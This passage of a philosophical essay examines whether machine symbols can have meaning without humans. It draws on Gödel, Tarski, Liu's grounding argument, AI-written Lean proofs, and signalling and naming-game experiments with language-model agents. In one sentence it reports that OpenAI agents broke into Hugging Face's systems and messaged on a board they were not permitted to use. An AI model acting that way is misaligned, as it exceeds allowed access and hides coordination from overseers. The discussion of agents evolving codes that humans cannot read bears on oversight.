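Gödel's theorem implies that when a program can list the axioms, some of these structures also differ in which sentences are true. Since the theory doesn't prove γ, there is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true and γ is false. In that structure, some object satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of γ". No ordinary number satisfies it, so the object must be one of the extra ones, and the "proof" it codes would have infinitely many steps. A program that had only the axioms couldn't rule out this reading of "number" and "proof".

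A person who had only the axioms couldn't single out the ordinary numbers either, so people must have something more if their word "number" means those numbers. One candidate is a stronger axiom about all sets of numbers. It excludes the extra objects that the usual axioms allow, but only if "all sets" already has its intended meaning. Another candidate is the ability to calculate. In 1959, Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no program can do addition in a countable non-standard structure that satisfies the usual axioms of arithmetic. So if "plus" has to refer to an operation its users can carry out, it can't refer to addition in one of those structures.

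One could object that "program" needs interpreting too, and that on a non-standard reading a program might run for a non-standard number of steps. This repeats Putnam's "just more theory" objection, and Lewis could again reply that the users have to be able to do the calculation, not just accept a sentence about it. Machines can add, so this way of fixing the numbers doesn't favour people over machines.

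### Liu's argument about grounding

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, applies the diagonal lemma to grounding itself. As in Harnad's dictionary, other symbols define each symbol, except for a set *G* of symbols that get their meaning from outside. Let *C*(*s*) contain the symbol *s*, the symbols that define it, the symbols that define those, and so on. Then *s* is *groundable* if

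*C*(*s*) ∩ *G* ≠ ∅,

so that its definitions lead to at least one grounded symbol. If a moisture sensor grounds "wet", for instance, then "water" and "leak" are groundable too, because their definitions lead back to it. Liu argues in four steps:

1. Suppose *G* is empty. A system that can express "groundable" has a sentence that is true exactly when that sentence isn't groundable. If it is groundable, the system refutes it. If it isn't, the system proves a sentence that is meaningless by the system's own standards. So a closed system can't ground its own symbols.
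2. Suppose *G* is a finite stock of grounded symbols. There is again a sentence, ν, that is true exactly when ν isn't groundable. If ν were groundable, the system would refute it, which Liu takes to contradict the system's consistency. So ν isn't groundable, though the system proves it, and a finite stock is never enough.
3. No general rule inside the system could ground such sentences as they turn up. The system can't deduce a symbol for a new experience. If it connected ν to an old grounded symbol instead, it would make ν false after having proved it.
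4. A fixed algorithm outside the system could decide when to ground a symbol. But the system and the algorithm together form a larger fixed system, and the second step applies to that.

Liu concludes that grounding must be an open-ended process that no algorithm can carry out.

Liu shows in an appendix that such a system can express groundability, because tracing definitions is a mechanical task. This makes groundability very unlike truth. If the dictionary is finite, a program can correctly work out for every sentence, including ν, whether its words lead back to *G*. Liu claims that this is always possible, but with infinitely many symbols the search may never end. When *G* is empty, the answer is always no, so the system can prove that ν isn't groundable, and so prove ν, without contradicting itself. The proof would be about ungrounded symbols, but we already knew they were ungrounded because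 we had assumed that *G* was empty.

The second step fails because a groundable sentence can be false. "Water is dry", for example, contains grounded words and is false. If ν is groundable, then ν is false, and the system correctly refutes it. A system is inconsistent if it both proves and refutes the same sentence, but nothing here makes this system prove ν.

Whether ν is groundable depends on its vocabulary, which consists of arithmetical words such as "plus", "times" and "not". Suppose a machine learned "plus" by counting pumps as engineers delivered them. Then "plus" is grounded, and ν is groundable and false. If none of the vocabulary is groundable, then ν isn't groundable, but neither is "2 + 2 = 4" or the rest of arithmetic.

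Even if every system did contain one ungroundable sentence, it is unclear why that would affect the other sentences. "Leak" would still lead back to the moisture sensor. Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which Liu cites, uses a different notion of groundedness but shows that such exceptions can be harmless. It starts with sentences that don't mention truth, then gives truth values to sentences about those, and so on. "This sentence is not true" never gets a truth value, but this doesn't affect "It is true that snow is white", which gets one early on.

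In the third step, a sentence that was true becomes false, which is not a contradiction. A maintenance program can prove from its records that a valve is open and then close it by following a rule. In the same way, changing the system's definitions changes what ν is about. Liu is right that a system can't deduce a new experience, but a program with a sensor doesn't have to deduce one. The fourth step has the same problem, because Liu's outside algorithm receives only the first system's state and no sensor data. If the algorithm also read a sensor, its initial rules would no longer determine everything it did. The fourth step also relies on the mistake in the second step.

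At any given moment, people have finite vocabularies and have had finitely many experiences, so they fit Liu's description of a system with a finite stock. Both people and machines with sensors can go on having new experiences. If the fourth step worked, it would therefore apply to people too, unless no algorithm describes what they do.

### A second machine as the metalanguage

If we replace "groundable" with "true", the diagonal argument becomes valid, but then it just proves Tarski's theorem. Tarski's remedy was a metalanguage, and it doesn't matter who or what uses it.

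Suppose program A reasons in the ordinary first-order theory of arithmetic. Program B has all of A's vocabulary and axioms, plus the predicate "true-in-A" with rules for applying it. A simple equation is true-in-A if its two sides have the same value. "*X* and *Y*" is true-in-A if *X* and *Y* both are, and "not *X*" is true-in-A if *X* isn't. "Every number is *F*" is true-in-A if "0 is *F*", "1 is *F*" and all the rest are. If B can also use mathematical induction with its new predicate, it can prove that A's axioms are true-in-A and that A's rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. B can then prove that A is consistent and that A's sentence γ, which A couldn't prove, is true.

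B can't define truth for its own language, but program C could define it for B's language. A person using a precise language that met Tarski's conditions also couldn't define truth for that language within it.

If we add words for the building's equipment to both languages, B can also express that "Tank leaks" is true-in-A exactly when the tank leaks. This doesn't explain how B's own words came to mean anything, but a human metalanguage wouldn't explain how a person's words came to mean anything either.

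### Are people exempt?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that the limits set by Gödel's theorem do not apply to people. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) summarise the argument as the claim that people can see that sentences like γ are true, and so can have mathematical insights that no machine can have. If this argument were right, it would supply the premise that Liu's conclusion needs to separate people from machines.

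However, people can see that γ is true *if* the theory is consistent, and ordinary theories of arithmetic can prove that too. By Gödel's second theorem, these theories can't prove their own consistency. People can often establish that somebody else's theory is consistent, but so can program B. To do better than every machine, people would need to know that their own principles of reasoning are consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan report a core objection to Lucas and Penrose, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege, for example, published a system of logic whose axioms he took to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

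Even a successful version of the argument would be about what people can prove. Showing that "leak" means nothing without people would require a further argument.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a more limited result about a program A that checks whether other programs always stop. A is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People *trust* A if they assume that it is accurate. The theorem is that if A is accurate and people trust it, those people can solve some problem that A can't.

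The problem arises with a program *D* that takes as input another program *P* and a record *T*. If *T* is a genuine record of A concluding that *P* always stops, *D* runs *P* on the pair (*P*, *T*) and returns a different answer from *P*'s. Otherwise *D* stops immediately. If A is accurate, *D* always stops, because it runs *P* only when *P* always stops. But an accurate A can't conclude that *D* always stops. If it did, *D* could be given its own code and the record of that conclusion. *D* would then have to run itself on the same input and return a different answer from its own, so it would never stop, and A would have been wrong.

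People who trust A can therefore conclude that the new program always stops, while A has to answer "don't know". But their proof assumes that A is accurate, and a second program that made this assumption could give the same proof, so the advantage comes from being a reasoner other than A. Panigrahy and Sharan define trust in terms of individuals, but nothing in the argument requires the individuals to be human.

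Another recent theorem is about how much work it takes to check an interpretation. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, imagines an AI system told to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. The system can read each instruction in two ways. "Helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or also correcting other people's. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Some of these readings conflict. For example, Young supposes that the system can't do what users ask without recording the conversation, and that it can correct people only if it reads "helpful" as serving their best interests.

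With *n* ambiguous terms there are 2^*n* combinations. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that the worst cases of such problems take impractically long when *n* is large. This limits what can be checked in practice, not what a system can mean, and it also applies to people checking their own rules. Many cases are easy, including the example, which has only eight combinations. Five of them satisfy the constraints, so even a complete check would not show which one the people who wrote the instructions had in mind.

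### What a computer-checked proof secures

The same gap between consistency and intended meaning now matters in mathematical practice. Lean is a programming language in which people and machines can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and definitions. According to Lean's reference manual, this check is meaningful only if the formal statement means what people intend.

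The kernel can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed, that made a bogus proof appear as checked. But even a perfect kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one its title suggests. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looks at a large collection of results from OpenAI. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

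Buzzard also gives an example of a misstated theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove it would expose the mistake.

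Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), Jireh Loreaux jokes about finding Fermat's lost proof with the help of a line, hidden in 500 files, that makes every power equal to 1. The theorem then reduces to 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, because it correctly proves the statement as defined in those files, even though that statement is no longer Fermat's.

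In August 2026, a team of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about eleven days. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote all the other statements and checked one another's. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after only arguing about a particular case. Another agent then computed that case and showed that the lemma was false.

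Anthropic's team rebuilt the whole proof from its source code and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel also accepted it. The team checked the statement with a program called comparator, which confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in a short reference file. That file relies only on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose definitions human experts have checked. This rules out a trick like Loreaux's. The build also derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents had proved. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran comparator himself.

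So people established what the final statement means by reading one line and the definitions it depends on, and a program, the kernel, checked that the proof proves that line. Nobody had to establish what the other theorems mean. Several are named after famous results but cover only special cases of them. This can't weaken the conclusion, because the kernel has checked that the final statement follows from what those theorems state.

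The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the basic building blocks of the finite ones. These fall into infinite families, with 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under the direction of its staff. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published one.

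Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so there was no trusted statement to compare with. The definitions the theorem needs take up about 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

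Proving the theorem is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group had accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the agents couldn't have proved it. But a proof is weaker evidence against definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove. The theorem would be trivial if one entry on the list applied to every finite group, or if the definition of "simple" were so narrow that hardly any groups satisfied it.

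Independent definitions would help rule out these mistakes. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups separately and proves how many elements each has and that it is simple. If someone proved that these groups match the corresponding entries in Tau Ceti, Lean could check that proof too. People would then have to trust only that the two sets of definitions don't contain the same mistake.

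Somebody has to compare a Lean statement with human mathematics because the question is whether it expresses what *mathematicians* mean. This supports the access claim, at least for people who want to know which theorem a machine has proved. It doesn't support the upkeep claim, because a definition in Tau Ceti that describes the wrong group does so before anyone reads it. Even if all the mathematicians were gone, comparator could still match a new proof to the statement they left in Mathlib.

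Machines that had never received human data would have no such statement to match. They might still use their own signals to count their pumps and work out how many they would have after a delivery. If they later proved something about those signals, they could test whether their axioms gave the same totals as their counting.

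## Can machines settle meanings among themselves?

Two programs that share no language can't discuss what "k7" will mean. Human language seems to face the same difficulty, and Bertrand Russell mocked the idea that speechless elders once met to choose a word for cows. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how a group can have conventions without ever having agreed on them.

Lewis starts from *coordination problems*, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do, and everybody gains if their actions fit together. If a phone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait, and it hardly matters which. Suppose that in some town the original caller always rings back. For Lewis, this is a convention if people there do it, expect one another to do it, and want to do it as long as the others do, even though the opposite rule would have worked as well.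 They must also all know this about one another. Nobody has to propose the rule. If the caller happened to ring back last time and it worked, both people have some reason to expect the same next time.

### Two signals and a valve

Lewis treated signals in the same way. Suppose only program A can read a moisture sensor, and only program B can open or close the valve. There is a leak half the time. A can send "k7" or "m2", and B can close the valve or leave it open. Both programs score 1 if B closes the valve during a leak or leaves it open when there is none. Otherwise both score 0.

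A has four possible rules for sending and B has four for responding. The table gives the average score for each combination.

| A's rule | B closes on "k7" only | B closes on "m2" only | B always closes | B never closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "k7" for a leak, "m2" for none | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| "m2" for a leak, "k7" for none | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always "k7" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always "m2" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

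Lewis called the two perfect combinations *signalling systems*. Once the programs reach either one, a program that changes its rule alone lowers both scores. Nothing about the signals favours one system over the other. The programs can also get stuck in a worse combination. If A always sends "k7" and B always closes the valve, neither can raise its score by changing its rule alone, and B is wrong half the time.

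Lewis's definition requires expectations and preferences, so it doesn't explain how signalling could begin among things that have neither. Brian Skyrms took up that problem in *Signals* (2010), using learners that only repeat what has worked.

Imagine that A has two urns, one for when there is a leak and one for when there isn't. Each starts with a ball marked "k7" and a ball marked "m2". B has an urn for each signal, and each starts with a ball marked "close" and a ball marked "open". To act, a program draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and puts it back. After a success, each program adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn.

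Suppose that in the first round there is a leak, A draws "k7" and B draws "close". A's urn for leaks now has two "k7" balls and one "m2" ball, and B's urn for "k7" has two "close" balls and one "open" ball. At the next leak, the chance of success is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18,

up from a half. When there is no leak, the chance falls for the moment to 5/12, because "k7" now makes B more likely to close the valve. But for the same reason, "m2" now works better than "k7" when there is no leak, so A will tend to add "m2" balls to that urn. One lucky success with "k7" has started to give both signals a use.

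Skyrms and three mathematicians, Raffaele Argiento, Robin Pemantle and Stanislav Volkov, proved that in this game the learners approach one of the two signalling systems with probability 1. The result depends on having two equally likely states. If leaks are rare, a program that never closes the valve is nearly always right, and the learners can settle on never closing it. With three or more states, they can end up using one signal for two states. Natural selection can replace learning in the simple game. If programs multiply according to their scores, almost any starting mixture of rules leads to a signalling system.

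Skyrms measures how much information "k7" carries about a leak by comparing the probability of a leak, given the signal, with its probability overall:

log₂ [*p*(leak | "k7") / *p*(leak)].

At the start, "k7" carries 0 bits about whether there is a leak. After the first success, a leak has probability 4/7 given "k7", so the signal carries about 0.19 bits. In a signaling system where "k7" is sent only when there is a leak, it carries 1 bit about the leak, but also 1 bit about the closing of the valve. We therefore can't tell from this measure whether "k7" is a report that water is escaping or an order to close the valve. Lewis thought this depended on which side had discretion. "k7" is more like a report if B can weigh it against other evidence before acting, and more like an order if A works out what B should do and B simply obeys. Neither side has discretion in the urn model, so here "k7"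 is partly a report and partly an order.

### How a group comes to share a word

Signalling games usually have two players. In the 1990s the computer scientist Luc Steels used what became known as the *naming game* to study how a whole population could come to share a vocabulary. Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and colleagues published a very simple version in 2006. Two agents meet at random, and one of them names an object, inventing a word if it has none. If the other agent doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list of names for that object. If it knows the word, both agents delete every other word they have for the object.

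At first the agents invent many words and pass them around, so their lists grow. Eventually one word happens to become slightly more common than the rest. It then succeeds more often, and each success deletes competing words, so the group suddenly settles on a single word. No agent needs to know what the whole group is doing. Steels also tried language games with physical equipment. In the Talking Heads experiment, agents looked at geometric shapes through movable cameras. These studies showed that a shared vocabulary doesn't need a central authority, and researchers later found the same among people playing laboratory games.

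In the simple naming game, though, both agents already have the object identified, so the word gives the listener no new information. Program B, by contrast, can get information about a leak only from the signal. Agreement on a word is therefore weaker evidence of meaning than success in a signalling game, and even that success can mislead an observer.

### Talking about noise

In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) reserve the term "emergent language research" for work with agents that have had no earlier training. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), for example, agents that foraged together learned from scratch both how to act and what to signal. Their signals came to share several features with human language. For instance, the forms were arbitrary, agents could signal about things that weren't present, and new agents could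 learn the signals from old ones. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the imagined case of machines that invent "k7" without human data.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found a good reason to be careful about translating such signals into English, even when the signals work. They repeated an experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues in which two small networks played a guessing game with photographs. The Sender saw two pictures, one of which was the target, and sent one of a hundred symbols. The Receiver saw the same pictures in random order and had to pick the target. The pictures showed 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets, and the two in each round were always of different kinds. If a pair of networks did well, one might expect its symbols to stand for these kinds.

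Of 100 pairs of networks with different random starting values, 96 learned the game. Bouchacourt and Baroni then compared how the two networks in a pair arranged the pictures by similarity. The Sender's and Receiver's arrangements matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the arrangement in the input data. For the Sender, the similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

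Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks picked the target 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also trained networks on a harder game, in which the Sender might see one beaver and the Receiver a different one. This should have encouraged the networks to use symbols for kinds of thing. Only 19 of the 100 pairs learned the game, and the best pair still scored 87 per cent on noise. When the other patch of noise became the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. The symbols seem to have marked some difference between the two inputs, regardless of what the pictures showed.

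An observer who saw only the trials with photographs could have kept a long, accurate record of successes and still wrongly translated one of the symbols as "beaver". The symbols can still have meaning. On Millikan's account of function, a signal is about whatever had to be the case for the receiver's response to succeed, and here that seems to be a difference in low-level visual features for which English has no word. The access claim looks stronger after this experiment, since people need some comparison with their own words to say what a symbol means. But success at the task gave them the wrong comparison, and only the trials with noise revealed the error.

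The networks also relied partly on human data. They developed their own symbols, but another network, trained on pictures that people had labeled, first processed the photographs for them.

### The same eyes

Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, studied how much such a ready-made view of the world contributes to agreement. The learners are very simple. The basic one averages the vectors of a few example pictures for each word, then labels a new picture with the word whose average is closest. All the learners use the same fixed vision network. The words are nonsense from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", and the learners treat them as bare labels, so the words' associations can't help.

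Words for a single category, such as frogs, were the easiest to learn. Words that covered two similar-looking categories were also fairly easy, but accuracy was little better than chance for words that joined very different ones, as a word for both frogs and lorries would. Vera then chose pairs of categories whose similarity in appearance did not match their similarity in meaning. Appearance explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy left after allowing for meaning, while meaning explained almost none of the variation left after allowing for appearance.

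Several learners that had seen different examples still converged on a shared use of the words. But a comparison with learners that got no feedback from one another showed that most of this agreement came from their shared vision. Lewis thought that some candidates for reference are more natural than others, and in this experiment the same groupings did come naturally to learners with the same vision. However, Vera had decided in advance what the words covered and chosen the examples to match, so the learners did not settle that themselves.

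Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, let the agents choose the words. They imagine robots exploring one of Jupiter's moons and finding things that no human language has a name for. Their simulation represented these things with computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. Each agent consisted of a language model, a private list of words and the vision network CLIP. A speaker chose a picture and a three-syllable word for it that wasn't in an English dictionary. The hearer saw the same picture and had to name it without knowing the speaker's word. Afterwards both learned whether the words matched and what the other had chosen.

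Groups of up to twenty agents agreed on words for up to ten pictures. Two agents with three pictures needed about 16 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent consensus, while twenty agents with ten pictures needed about 4,572. In a group of five agents with five pictures, two agents first succeeded in round 35, and there were no failures after round 165. As in the older naming games, the number of words rose sharply and then fell, usually to one for each picture.

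Sendra-Arranz and colleagues regard these words as newly grounded in perception, since the pictures were unlike anything in the agents' training. The made-up words were new, but it is less clear that the agents' way of seeing was. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures, and it gave every agent the same vector for the same picture. It also supplied English descriptions, chosen from about 3,000 nouns and adjectives. It described some of the alien objects as "rock" or "creature", so human words already applied to them. The hearer also saw the object before choosing a word, so it never had to learn anything from the speaker's word. The experiment shows that such agents can agree on labels for what they already see alike. If one robot had to find a mineral from another's description, success would be better evidence that the words had become informative.

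### A letter that names nothing

Language models can also agree on a name that refers to nothing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of the same model into a group and paired them at random. In each round, each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five rounds and its score, but it wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

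With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. Three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 reached agreement too. An agent that succeeded in its first round nearly always kept its letter for the next, and one that failed nearly always switched, so a very simple habit may explain most of the agreement.

For these agents, the letters weren't quite as interchangeable as Lewis's definition would require. When agents could use the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", because single agents already preferred it. In another test with only two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 began by choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. But after playing M against Q, and then Q against M, an agent chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After the same history with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent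 of the time. Groups therefore leaned towards M, though single agents had shown no clear preference at the start. These preferences presumably come from the models' training, so human text may have influenced which convention the groups adopted, even though no person chose it.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert a whole group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups normally kept a letter throughout the experiment, but groups running Llama 3.1 gave up the weaker of the two letters even without these agents.

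This is convincing evidence that language models can form conventions without anyone arranging the result. It isn't evidence about reference, because the letter the agents converge on stands for nothing in the game, just as "cheese" stands for nothing when people say it for a photo.

### Objects called "red"

*Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes experiments in which the agents had something to refer to. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents based on Qwen, a family of language models, labelled the objects with words like "red" and "green", although they had received no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with 16 per cent for agents from different groups.

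In that comparison, one group could call the first object "red" and the second "green" while another did the reverse, but since the objects are all alike, the two groups would differ only in the numbering. Baronchelli therefore matched the objects across groups in whatever way made the groups agree most, and agreement between groups was still 16 per cent. The words had acquired uses local to each group, though agreement within groups, at 63 per cent, was well short of complete.

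Within a group, "red" seems to label an object without describing it, so an agent that calls an object "red" needn't represent it as having a colour. A person reading the log would understand every word but could still wrongly conclude that the objects were coloured. Familiar words can therefore be more misleading than "k7", which looks as if it needs translating.

Baronchelli and colleagues also tracked names that agents coined in larger simulated worlds and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one simulated town, agents used "clean null" for a claim that had been put to a proper test and shown no effect. One agent then made it a result code in a tool for grading claims. To understand the code, a reader had to know what qualified as a proper test in that tool. Of the 50 tools that agents built in these towns, 29 were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. If an agent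 can run a tool by calling its name, the name is causally connected to that particular tool, whether or not a person is watching.

Something similar happened outside a planned study of language. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have. Baronchelli recounts that the name "RESETWATCH" first appeared in one agent's message about a reset. A second agent then gave the name to a system it had made for recording resets of their environment. The first use may have come to name that system only because the second agent later applied the name to it, much as Michaelson suggests for "Madagascar".

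### New language or encoded English?

The names in those towns and on the message board were all recognisable as English. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, found conditions under which language models stop writing anything people can read. In their main scenario, which Schmidt Sciences' *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026) describes, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger can see its colours and hear its sounds but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. The doctor who does is on the phone and can't see the patient, which gets worse the longer their messages take.

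This setup is much closer to Lewis's signalling game than a contest to choose the same letter is, because each agent has information the other needs. The agents began in English, and their messages got shorter over repeated rounds. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand*, a 2026 news report from ummid.com, gives an example from the project. A full English sentence became "@D8fB" a few rounds later, and the other agent still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything.

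Such codes arose only when the agents were under pressure to be brief, ran on strong models, and had a debriefing between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. Passing a code on was easier than inventing one. New agents learned it just from its use and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models could learn a code they couldn't have invented.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the results new languages, but a shorthand for English could have all the features they report. They found that the parts of a message combine to give the meaning of the whole, that agents form new signs from old ones in regular ways, and that the results differ from the English the models would normally produce. Telegraph companies used code books that replaced whole phrases with a few letters. Nobody outside the office could read the messages, but each group of letters still stood for an English phrase.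 Agents that are fluent in English and can confer between rounds could make their own code book. The sign "@D8fB" would then get its meaning from the English sentence it replaced, as "Neptune" got its reference from Leverrier's description.

The newcomers are better evidence that the codes have some independence, because they learned from use rather than from a list of definitions. But they also knew English, so they could have learned the code by working out which English phrase each sign replaced. The evidence would be stronger if agents with no English could learn the code, or if it came to mark distinctions that its inventors could not express briefly in English. Until someone shows one of these, "encoded English with rules of its own" seems a safer description than "new language".

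### How much came from people

The experiments differ so much in what people contributed that they can't all be evidence for the same thing. The table lists those with the least human input first.

| Experiment | What people supplied | What the machines settled |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's urns | the states, signals, acts and scores | which signal goes with which state |
| *From Grunts to Lexicons* | the simulated world and its task | the signals and how to use them |
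| Bouchacourt and Baroni | photographs and a vision network trained on human labels | which difference each symbol marks |
| Vera | a vision network and examples of each word | very little beyond agreement in use |
| Sendra-Arranz and colleagues | a language model, a vision network trained on captions, and English descriptions | a made-up word for each picture |
| Ashery and colleagues | a language model, instructions and a list of letters | which letter to use |
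| Baronchelli | a language model and a guessing game | which English word goes with which object |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | a language model and a medical emergency | a short code for a shared task |

(The last four all depend on language models, and their order matters less.)

Only the experiments at the top of the table bear directly on the origin claim. They show that signals can acquire a regular and useful connection with states of the world without any human language as input. Whether such signals have meaning depends on the account of meaning. An urn has no intentions, so on Grice's view it means nothing by "k7", and Masi would deny it meaning because it has no experience. Under teleosemantics, however, "k7" does have meaning, because the programs repeat it as a result of its past success in matching leaks. If teleosemantics is right, the origin claim fails even for a system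 as simple as a few urns of balls.

A defender could object that Skyrms chose the scores, but in the version with natural selection, a score is just a rate of copying, and the mathematics is the same whether a person or the water determines that rate. No machines have yet begun signalling without a builder, so that part of the second test case is supported by a proof about a model but not by an experiment.

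The experiments with language models can't count against the origin claim, because everything these agents do depends on human text. They are more relevant to upkeep. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' scenario, the agents kept coordinating and newcomers learned the code without needing a person to interpret the messages, which people couldn't have read anyway. This is evidence against the modest upkeep claim, that use breaks down unless humans keep checking it, but not against the strict claim, that a signal is meaningless without human interpretation however steadily machines use it.

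Even the evidence about the modest claim is limited. In Ashery and colleagues' groups, each agent's memory of recent rounds changed, but its underlying network did not. While the agents settled on a letter, their English, including their understanding of the instructions, stayed as training had left it. The convention therefore formed against a fixed background that people had supplied. Machines that went on retraining one another after human extinction would have no such fixed background.

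## What keeps machine meanings stable?

Suppose ten programs look after a water tank and use the word "stale" for water that has stood for more than a week. Every winter, new programs replace them and learn the word from the past year's messages. Water that has stood for a long time is usually warm, so one year the new programs learn to use the word based on temperature. The next summer, they call the water stale on every hot day, even if the tank was filled an hour ago. The meaning of "stale" has changed from old to warm, even though all ten programs agree every time they use it, because they learned it from the same messages.

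Agreement at one time differs from stability over time, and both differ from accuracy. If the float in the tank's gauge jams, the programs could all report "full" every day while the tank is empty. They would use the word uniformly and perhaps steadily, but every message would be false. Messages can also stay true while meanings change. If the programs swap the meanings of "k7" and "m2" overnight, their messages can be true both before and after.

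A mistaken use of a word may in time become its meaning, as it did with "Madagascar". We can't tell from a record of agreement whether this has happened.

Many experiments on machine signalling measure agreement rather than stability. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents that saw only images learned partly by imitating one another. Their symbols came to match visual attributes that people had noted in the images, and the matches were much more consistent across agents than in a comparison system. This is good evidence that imitation helps a group share its symbols, but it doesn't show whether the symbols would still mark the same attributes after the group had retrained itself a hundred times.

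### Language drift

In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned from bargaining dialogues between people, then practised on each other with training that favoured better deals. When both programs kept learning, their messages moved away from human English. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes the results as repetitive strings that scored well on the negotiation and read like nonsense to people. The researchers changed the training so that only one program kept learning, while its partner stayed fixed after learning from the human dialogues. The learner then had to keep writing messages its partner could respond to. Newspapers misreported this change as Facebook shutting down a secret language in a panic.

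Researchers call this departure from human usage *language drift*. It needn't destroy meaning, since a string that no human could read might still have conveyed to the other program which items were on offer. Drift can also be invisible to a reader, as it was with "stale".

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained one program to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. Both first learned from human translations, but further training rewarded them only for the final German. The German improved, while the English became a worse translation of the French.

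One remedy was to reward the first program for English to which a language model assigned a high probability. This keeps the sentences fluent, but they can still be wrong. If the first program wrote "cat" for dogs and the second learned to translate "cat" as the German word for dog, the German would be correct and the English would still look normal. Lee, Cho and Kiela therefore added photographs, and also rewarded English that matched the picture it was meant to describe. The two constraints together worked best. Pictures help because they connect particular words with particular scenes, which fluency doesn't do. But people had taken and captioned the pictures, so this too brought in human data.

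### Model collapse

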